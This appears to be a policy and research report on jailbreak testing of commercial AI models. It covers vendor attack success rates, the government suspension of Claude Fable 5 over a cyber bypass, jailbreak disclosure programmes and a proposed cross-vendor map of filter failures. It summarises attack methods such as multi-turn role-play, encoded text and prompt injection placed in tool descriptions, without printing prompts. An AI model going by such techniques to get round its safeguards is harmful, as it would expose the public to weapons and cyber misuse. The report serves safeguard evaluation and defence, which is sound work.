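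FAR.AI used the results to propose a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A vendor meets it by deploying reasonable, state-of-the-art defences, so that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably produces harmful help in the five domains. The recommended defences include monitors on a model's reasoning and activations, filters that can read encoded text and use earlier messages as context, and tests that combine several techniques. FAR.AI argues that other vendors already use such defences, so a system that fails has weaknesses its developer could have fixed. It stresses that passing doesn't make a system secure.

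The standard uses evidence from other vendors sensibly, since at least 116 combinations broke two companies' products. The case for any particular defence is weaker, because the researchers credit layered defences for the two strong results but tested each service from the outside and couldn't switch off one layer at a time. They shared an unredacted version with the companies, whose engineers are better placed to find out which layer stopped which attack.

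### Weaknesses change between versions

Grok's results show how quickly a vendor's weaknesses can change. Under expert guidance, the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found a similar number or more for Grok 4.5, and random search found more overall. Grok would therefore seem less secure to a tester who knew only the total, despite the improvement in biology.

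Later scores suggest an even larger change. F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25 in July, far below Claude Sonnet 5's 93.08. In a later ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, F5 Labs gave one configuration of Grok 4.7 a score of 93.31. *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing* (Franzen, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI released that model in September with a new set of safeguards. These safeguards may account for much of the rise. If so, the July results are a poor guide to the Grok that people now use.

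Some weaknesses do persist. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI report, found that a public jailbreak made for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attacks on that model succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A vendor releasing a new version should therefore retest old jailbreaks, even if it expects them to fail, and shouldn't assume that last year's weakest domain is still the weakest.

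### Why experts can still break every system

FAR.AI's two perfect results seem to conflict with those of the UK AI Security Institute. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the institute's team had jailbroken every model it had tried. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to help consistently with harmful work that takes many exchanges.

The difference lies mainly in how the attackers worked. FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance, with at most a scripted follow-up. The researchers left out methods that adapt attacks to the target's responses because these would have cost too much to run at this scale, though they can be especially effective against well-defended systems. The institute's experts can spend hours on one model and invent new attacks for it, so they can break a system that resists 1,500 prepared combinations. Davies also spoke in December 2025,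 before the release of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The time needed to break safeguards has risen. Davies compared two unnamed models released six months apart. The team broke the older one in about 10 minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed more than 7 hours for the newer one. Breaking one model's protections against biological misuse took about 5 hours, while breaking its protections in other areas took about 10 minutes. FAR.AI similarly found biology to be the best-defended domain. Davies called time a rough measure, and it depends on what the experts already know.

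More capable models were not much harder to break. In a public competition that the institute ran with the testing company Gray Swan, models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack ($R^2$ = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and safety training. In July, F5 Labs also found that leading models had fairly similar capability scores but very different security scores.

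The institute's record is not evidence that jailbreaks transfer, because a team that breaks every system may have used a different attack on each. Covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office in spring 2026 have the same limitation. The office obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). But it tested each product with only one of two scenarios, so the results can't show whether the same approach would have worked on all four.

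### Conversations change the ranking

A ranking can also depend on whether the attacker sends one message or holds a conversation. Cisco, which sells security products, tested both methods on 15 closed models for a May 2026 report. It sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made a total of 6,986 attacks across the 15 models in conversations where the attacker could respond to refusals. Some results differed greatly between the two methods.

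| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

For eight of the 15 models, the two attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in conversations, by as much as 34.74 points for Nova Lite. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of any model in conversations, at 7.89%.

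Those lower rates are surprising, because an attacker who can send several messages can always stop after one. The two tests may have used different mixes of requests, or the conversations may have opened with weaker prompts. Part of the change in ranking could therefore come from what the attackers asked for. Cisco also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of finished products, so its rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's.

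Settings also mattered. Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its failure rate in conversations by 44.83 points, a drop almost as large as the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. A jailbreak report that names the model but omits such a setting may be useless to other testers.

In Cisco's results, the success rate of each conversational strategy, such as role-play or rewording a refused request, differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models. Averaging across models would hide these differences, as it would for one of the techniques in Xu and colleagues' study.

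FAR.AI's good results in biology may not hold up in conversations either. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers had got major chatbots to provide information on biological weapons within five turns. This is easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak, but a vendor that tested only prepared single messages would have missed the problem.

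### Systems released since July

Tests of newer systems still find differences between vendors. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical or biological weapons. Its November 2026 results for three models follow.

| Model | Vendor | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% |
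| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models again did better than Google's, though the gap looks much smaller than in FAR.AI's test. All three were slightly easier to break in biology than in chemistry, the reverse of the pattern in July. The attacks and requests differed, so the reversal doesn't mean that biological safeguards have deteriorated, but it is a reason not to assume that biology is generally the best-protected domain.

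Even at the lowest of these rates, 1.4% per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and one success isn't a universal jailbreak. Vendors can also reduce the risk by detecting and banning users who make many attempts, a defense that tests of individual prompts don't measure.

Open-weight models remain much easier to break. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests but up to 99.4% under a single attack. Judged on plain requests alone, it would look about as safe as the best commercial systems in FAR.AI's July test.

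None of these attack success rates shows how often a system refuses legitimate requests. FAR.AI's test contained no harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index, launched on 1 December, that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones on the same subjects. The index tests closed models through their vendors' own services and open-weight models without separate safety classifiers. This reflects what an attacker would face in each case, but a low score for an open-weight model doesn't show how safe a product built on it would be with filters added.

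## The suspension of Claude Fable 5: a dispute over whether a failure was shared

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5, one of the two systems that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, because of a reported jailbreak. Officials said the jailbreak exposed a dangerous model. Anthropic replied that other companies' models gave the same help without a jailbreak. Neither side showed whether the jailbreak would also get past other vendors' filters.

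### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger filters. Fable 5 was open to the public, while only a small group of vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. On June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's filters. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

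Amazon's researchers had found a narrow bypass in the cyber domain. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, with this bypass, Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

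Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown then met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, who said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). On June 26, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, the less filtered model, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

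Between the order and Fable 5's return, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported behaviour. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A user might therefore still get this help unless Opus refuses, so the classifier does more to limit access to the capabilities Fable has beyond Opus than to keep these vulnerabilities hidden.

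Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for and address security risks, work with officials on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls. None of these conditions involved testing the technique on other vendors' filters.

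### What each side argued

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes a post in which David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave the government's side. Sacks said that the jailbreak got past the filters separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without providing details of the threat.

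An administration official also told Axios that other vendors' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This is a reasonable ground for treating Fable differently, because a gap in a filter matters more when the model behind it is more capable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. An attacker who gets a little past Fable's filters might later get further.

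Anthropic replied on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the bypass had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Testers from the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's filters without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new model.

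Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's findings after Anthropic shared them. She argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model had only given help that defenders need every day, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing software.

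Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said more narrowly in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable could demonstrate a vulnerability, but only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, that distinction holds only as long as Fable's filters work, which officials doubted.

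Stamos also led an open letter against the restrictions, and more than 40 security professionals had signed it by June 14. Moussouris appears to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's findings, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders value these models than of what the bypass could do. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, called the restriction a "very blunt instrument" that could drive foreign customers to Chinese models.

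Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new filters and agreed that both were extremely strong. Outsiders can't easily check this. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, shortly before the dispute officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations.

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Semafor reported that officials were also worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

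### Three separate questions

The two sides argued as if one fact would settle the matter, but three questions were in play, and each needs a different test.

| Question | How to test it | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the technique defeat other vendors' filters? | Try it on other vendors' systems that refuse the plain request | Unknown |
| Do other models give the same help without a bypass? | Make the plain request to other models | Yes, according to Anthropic |
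| Does the failure open a whole domain? | Try the technique on many kinds of harmful cyber request | No sign that it does |

According to Moussouris's account in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Amazon's researchers tested only three models, all of them Claude. Their tests therefore could not show whether the technique defeats other vendors' filters.

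Anthropic reports that in its tests, eight other models, including two from OpenAI and one from Moonshot, could all produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. But a model that gives the help without a jailbreak can't show whether the jailbreak transfers, because there is no refusal to overcome. If a model answers 95 of 100 plain requests, even a technique that defeats every filter could add only 5 more answers. If another vendor's system answered only 5 of the plain requests but 60 with the technique, that would be strong evidence of transfer.

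A fair test would therefore need a system with filters against this kind of request. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might have been suitable, since its service blocked most plain cyber requests in FAR.AI's test. But in late June only a short list of government-approved partners could use it, and its filters may not cover the kind of help Amazon's researchers obtained.

Anthropic's comparison shows that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but not that Fable's filter worked. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It says the bypass let through only requests within this safety margin. By that account, the filter did fail, but only on requests where a failure did little damage.

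The officials' fear that Fable could be turned into Mythos depends most on whether the failure opened a whole domain. Testers found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing, which is good evidence that it didn't, though Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

People kept confusing these questions after Fable returned. In July, *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, and called this "the same pattern" that had forced Fable 5 offline. However, the failure reported in Fable was narrow, unlike the universal jailbreaks in Sol. Both vendors' systems failed in the cyber domain, but that doesn't mean they shared a weakness.

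Anthropic is developing a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft separates two of the three questions. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools and how many offensive tasks it works on. It also scores how easily someone could find the technique and turn it into an attack. How much a jailbreak adds depends on what other tools are available at the time. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell vulnerability in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been rated severe. Today it would add nothing, because every scanner detects that vulnerability.

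None of the scores measures how many vendors' filters a technique defeats. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets the lowest rating, whatever its other properties. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Fable bypass would get that rating even if it worked on every vendor's filters. That makes sense for deciding how urgently Anthropic should respond, but other vendors would still want to know whether the bypass works on their filters, because the same technique might expose something more harmful in their systems.

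### Who learns of a shared flaw

If the technique did work on other vendors' filters, those vendors would need to know, but there is no dependable way to tell them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading vendors with definite routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then called xAI) in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

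The existing routes also restrict what researchers can say. OpenAI and Anthropic both require a non-disclosure agreement for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to tell a second vendor that the same jailbreak works on its product. Researchers who look for harmful outputs may also break a vendor's terms of use, and legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and says results are uneven even with personal contacts at those developers.

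Anthropic opened a less restrictive programme after the Fable dispute. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected vendors, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover other kinds of jailbreak.

A year earlier, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues had proposed a broader system, described in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). It would include a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to developers and track their fixes. Ruth Appel, one of the researchers, argued that such a centre is necessary because flaws in one system often occur in others with similar training data or architectures.

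The group has since built part of this system. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that organisations receiving reports rarely share them with others affected. The group's open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, lets a researcher fill in one form, with only six compulsory fields, and choose which developers, security bodies and databases should receive it. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), the tool was a demonstration when it launched in July 2026 and could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

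Zhu and colleagues overstate the case for sending reports widely when they say that an attack on one system "will likely succeed on another". The attacks that broke Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's test did not work as universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and adversarial images seldom transfer. Wide reporting may still be worthwhile even if most jailbreaks don't transfer, because a vendor can check an unnecessary warning with a quick test, while a missed warning could leave its users exposed.

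The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the bodies connected to FLARE-AI, already coordinates fixes between software companies and has taken reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Its experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure to affected vendors where they think it necessary, according to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

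Developers and the US government have also begun to share information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to exchange information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use this arrangement. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part, but a clearinghouse for software flaws won't necessarily pass information about jailbreaks between AI vendors.

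The main objection to wider sharing is that each additional recipient might leak the flaw, and a jailbreak that works on several products is especially valuable to an attacker. Vendors also work at different speeds, so one company's announcement of a fix could alert attackers while its competitors are still vulnerable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that non-disclosure agreements address a real danger. They propose that a central body vet the people who submit jailbreaks, notify all affected vendors at once and keep the findings confidential for a limited period. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms without publishing the full prompts.

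A time limit is useful only if vendors can fix the problem before it expires. Google has argued that jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and are therefore unsuited to disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after learning from a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier took less than three weeks, which supports their argument in the case of a narrow bypass. However, this quick fix also caused more false alarms.

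Some vendors may prefer not to receive reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a record of a known danger could help someone sue the developer for negligence. The Fable dispute gives vendors another reason for caution, because a report of one narrow bypass took a commercial product offline for nearly three weeks.

A coordinator could limit both leaks and needless warnings by testing a jailbreak technique first and telling only the vendors whose filters it defeats. The CERT Coordination Center's parent institute expects to examine flaws across platforms once FLARE-AI is connected to its system. Its staff would need permission to attack the vendors' products for such tests, and many outside researchers still lack that permission.

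## What a portable map of filter failures would need to contain

A warning about a jailbreak is useful to another vendor only if it describes the failure well enough for the vendor to judge whether its own system is likely to share it. A failure map would collect these descriptions in a structured record of which attack categories defeat which systems, and under which conditions. The map is portable if people can use its results from tested systems to predict where an untested one will fail.

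### What each entry should record

An entry needs both an attack category and a hazard category, because otherwise a tester can mistake a well-guarded subject for a weak attack. It should also state what the vendor meant the system to refuse. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four groups, from prohibited to benign. It wants to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but is less concerned about those they can. The same answer could therefore be a failure on one vendor's system and intended behaviour on another's. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.

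The version and date keep testers from applying an old result to a changed system. But vendors can change the model behind a product name without announcing it. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) check for this by sending a service a fixed set of prompts and comparing its answers with earlier ones from the model it is supposed to be. They tried this on 16 services with 500 prompts each, and allowed for variation in each service's answers to the same prompt.

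If an entry doesn't list the active filter layers, readers may blame a model for a gap in one product's filters. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends separate results for each major deployment, because a vendor may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms.

Training ancestry matters because, as Chang and colleagues found, even repeating a pretraining run changes which prompts a model fails on. The vendor's name is a poor substitute for ancestry. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) divides attacks into a grid of cells and compares the cells where five models failed. The overlap between two models is the number of cells where both failed, divided by the number where at least one did. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, from different vendors, had the highest overlap, 0.69, while pairs of Anthropic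 models had overlaps of 0.48 to 0.55. But overlap also rises with failure rates, so two unrelated models that each fail in 80% of cells would have an overlap of 0.67.

An entry also needs the failure rate on plain requests, so that readers can tell how much an attack adds.

The map would need repeated samples of each prompt on each system, so that chance isn't mistaken for a difference between systems. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one answer per prompt from each of 192 models, which is enough for averages over thousands of prompts but not for comparing two systems on a single prompt. If a prompt works half the time on each of two systems, single answers will disagree half the time, and the map will often show a failed transfer between systems that behave identically.

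The entry should also name the judge and give its error rate for each kind of attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares three judges on attacks against three models. The table shows the average success rates for two kinds of attack.

| Attack | Keyword check | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less common languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| A fictional scenario | 66% | 0% | 37% |

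The language attack looks much stronger when the classifier scores it than when Qwen3 does. The judges may define success differently, and how the researchers selected answers for scoring may also have contributed to the gap. If a map combined results from different judges, readers could therefore mistake a difference between judges for a difference between systems.

The map would also need to include failed transfers. Suppose testers take 40 jailbreaks that worked on one vendor's system and try them on another's, and 10 work. If the testers record only the successes, readers can't calculate the 25% transfer rate or compare it with the second system's general failure rate.

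The map should record patch status, including what the vendor fixed, because blocking one prompt may leave the technique working. This record also helps warn others when a known flaw remains open. For example, the public jailbreak in *Security Stress Test* still worked on DeepSeek's next model.

Another useful field is how often the system refuses harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that scored better on two tests of refusing harmful requests did worse on harmless requests that looked dangerous, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77.

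### Predicting one system from another

Once testers have filled in these fields, they can ask how much of a system's behaviour follows from general patterns. A simple model works with the odds of failure, which are the failure rate divided by the success rate of the filter. A system that fails 60% of the time has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If $p_{ik}$ is system $i$'s failure rate on attack category $k$, the model is

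$$\ln\frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} = s_i + c_k + g_{ik}$$

Here $s_i$ is how weak the system is in general, $c_k$ is how strong the category is in general, and the interaction $g_{ik}$ is any additional weakness or strength of that system against that category.

Suppose system A fails on 60% of role-play prompts and 20% of encoded prompts. Its odds of failure fall from 1.5 to 0.25, a factor of six. System B fails on 30% of role-play prompts, so its odds are 0.43. If system and prompt type don't interact, B's odds should also fall sixfold for encoded prompts, to 0.071.

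| System | Role-play | Encoded, predicted | Encoded, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | – | 20% |
| B | 30% | 6.7% | 25% |

The observed 25% corresponds to odds of 0.33, about 4.7 times the predicted odds, so B seems particularly weak against encoding. Subtracting percentages would not have worked, because A's rate fell by 40 points and taking 40 points from B's 30% would give a negative failure rate.

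The gap could also be due to chance if the tests were small. With 20 independent prompts for each of the four rates, the 95% interval for the factor of 4.7 would run from about 0.6 to 34, which includes 1, the value that means no interaction. With 100 prompts each, it would run from about 2 to 11. Someone looking for a weakness specific to one vendor therefore needs many more prompts than someone who only wants to know whether a category works at all.

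The smaller the interactions, the more portable the map. With 20 systems and 8 categories, a map has 160 failure rates. If every interaction were zero, 27 numbers would determine them all, and a tester could measure a new system in one category and predict its failure rates in the others. If interactions typically changed the odds by a factor of two in either direction, the 6.7% prediction would become a range of about 3% to 13%, which is still useful. A factor of five would widen the range to 1% to 26%.

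Interactions can be much larger than that. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injections against AI agents by putting identical text in either a tool's output or its description. Moving the text from the output to the description raised the attack's success rate on Gemini 3 Flash from 8.8% to 74.6%, but lowered it on GPT-4.1 from 54.9% to 6.8%. The odds of success rose about 30-fold on Gemini 3 Flash and fell about 17-fold on GPT-4.1. Across 13 models, the move reversed which model was more vulnerable in 35 of the 78 pairs. A map of attacks on agents would therefore also have to record where the text entered.

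Categories also leave out differences between individual prompts. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fits a similar statistical model to attack results. Even after allowing for the attack strategy and the subject of the request, a prompt one standard deviation above average had about seven times the average odds of success. That is more than the difference between role-play and encoding in the example, so a category's average is only a rough guide to any one prompt. Neither this study nor *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) included an interaction between model and attack strategy, although the 2026 study let the effects of language and of adding pictures vary between models. Without that interaction, an analysis assumes that strategies rank the same on every system, so it can't test whether a map of strategies is portable.

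Some interactions follow a pattern that a map can use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues modelled the chance that system $m$ responds safely to prompt $j$ as

$$P = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the system's general safety, $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty, $a_j$ is its discrimination and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. Discrimination measures how sharply a prompt separates safer systems from weaker ones. A one-point increase in $\theta_m$ multiplies the odds of a safe response by 2.7 if $a_j$ is 1 and by 20 if it is 3. In all eight of their benchmarks, a model in which every prompt had the same discrimination fitted significantly worse. Prompts therefore don't affect all systems equally, but one extra number per prompt can account for part of the difference.

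However, a single measure of safety explained only 47% of the variation in models' results across the benchmarks, while three measures explained 77%. Some of the benchmarks tested truthfulness or whether models refused harmless requests, so these figures don't show how many measures a map of jailbreaks would need.

### Testing the map on an unseen vendor

The decisive test of the map is to build it without any systems from one vendor, predict those systems' results, and repeat this for each vendor. Leaving out only one system would make the test too easy if the map still included a closely related system.

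They would compare the map's predictions with simpler ones based only on how often each prompt works on the other vendors' systems. Both methods should get the same few results from the new system to estimate its general weakness. If $E$ is the average squared difference between predicted and observed failure rates, the map's contribution is

$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{map}}}{E_{\text{difficulty}}}$$

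If the map's error were 0.03 and the error from prompt difficulty alone were 0.04, the gain would be 25%. A gain of zero or less would mean that the categories and other fields had added nothing. A map could achieve a gain despite large interactions if its fields predicted them. For example, if a map records that a guard reads only text, a reader can predict that the guard will miss requests in pictures.

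In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a similar but easier test. They repeatedly chose 50 of 79 models at random and used them to predict the overall attack success rates of the other 29. One method assumed no interactions and estimated each new model's general safety from its answers to a few prompts. With five prompts, its predictions were off by 12.5 percentage points on average. A combined method also measured how closely the new model's answers resembled those of known models, which reduced the average error to 10.8 points.

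The splits were random, so the known models could include others from the same vendor. The researchers predicted each model's overall rate, in which specific weaknesses and strengths partly cancel out. The result shows that a few prompts give a reasonable estimate of how weak a system is overall, but not that a map can predict which attacks will break it.

Helm and colleagues also tested whether defences carry over. They found the example refusal that worked best on one model, then added it to the prompts of other models. Across 30 models, an example chosen for another model from the same vendor lowered attack success by 28.6 points, no better than one chosen for a random model. An example chosen for the model with the most similar answers lowered it by 32.7 points, but with a different judge, its advantage over the same-vendor example shrank to about one point. This is more evidence that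 a map should record how systems behave and how their developers trained them, as well as who sells them.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, held out ten models at a time and predicted their safety rankings from short tests. The predicted rankings often correlated above 0.90 with those from the full benchmarks. This result, too, concerns each model's overall safety.

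Sakib and colleagues came closer to predicting interactions. For each model, they used results from three sets of agent tasks to predict whether injections in a fourth set would be riskier in tool outputs or in tool descriptions. They were right in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 60 to 65% for always choosing tool outputs, depending on how ties are counted. They had no comparable success when they held out a whole family of models, so a model's past weaknesses were somewhat useful for predicting its behaviour on new tasks, but other families' weaknesses were not. Jailbreaks may behave differently from injections, but this result is a reason not to assume that a map built from some vendors' systems will work for another vendor's.

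### What existing catalogues record

A failure map could list particular failures separately from general kinds of failure, as two shared catalogues in software security do. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw its own number. Its entry for Log4Shell, for example, lists the affected software, Apache's Log4j 2, and the affected versions. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of flaw regardless of product, and CVE entries often refer to it.

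The research organisation MITRE runs both lists, as well as ATLAS, which catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. The US standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that gives attacks common names and definitions. Neither ATLAS nor the NIST taxonomy measures how often a technique works on each vendor's system.

More recent proposals rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's draft adds up scores on four scales to reach a level from 0 to 4. Raters can then raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it. Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system in November 2026, covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Both follow CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS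 for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that AI companies have reached a conclusion that software security teams reached years ago.

| Scheme | Useful fields | What a failure map would add |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Product, affected versions, dates, often a fix | Failure rates, active filters, failed transfers |
| CWE | Kinds of weakness | Results for particular systems |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, countermeasures, case studies | Failure rates for each system and failed attempts |
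| NIST taxonomy | Attackers' goals, knowledge and abilities | Systems, dates and test results |
| Anthropic's draft | Severity, breadth, ease of use | Results on other vendors' filters |
| GovAI's proposal | Results by biological risk and deployment, false alarms, reassessment | Training ancestry, results for individual prompts |

GovAI's proposal has the most in common with a failure map. Under it, companies would report results on shared benchmarks and explain how they will update their assessments when new findings emerge. It covers only biological misuse. The minimum standard in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* covers more domains, but a pass or fail result doesn't show which attacks a system is weak against.

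Software vulnerability catalogues would have to change to include jailbreaks. A CVE entry normally lists a software version as either affected or unaffected, while a jailbreak may work on 5% of attempts against one system and 60% against another. Software vendors can also trace shared flaws through shared code. When researchers found Log4Shell, companies could check whether their products contained the affected versions of Log4j. AI developers seldom publish which base models, training data and teacher models they used. Even with that information, testers would have to try the jailbreak on each system, because related systems don't always fail on the same prompts.

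### Would a map help attackers?

The obvious objection to a failure map is that it would show attackers which product to try first and how. Anthropic's draft scale gives a jailbreak the highest discoverability score once the technique is public, so publishing complete techniques in the map would increase the severity of the failures it records.

A map could reduce the risk by giving different readers different levels of detail.

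| Readers | What they would see |
|---|---|
| The public | Failure rates by broad category, with versions, dates, active filters and judge error |
| Vetted testers and vendors | Descriptions of techniques, and results for individual prompts identified only by code |
| Affected vendors and a coordinator | Exact prompts and answers |

This has precedents. The AI Security Institute recommends sharing evidence with relevant outside reviewers and publishing a version, possibly with sensitive details removed. Gray Swan publishes results for each model it tests but keeps the test prompts private, mainly so that developers don't train on them. Vendors would also need a way to receive the confidential reports, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that few have a definite one.

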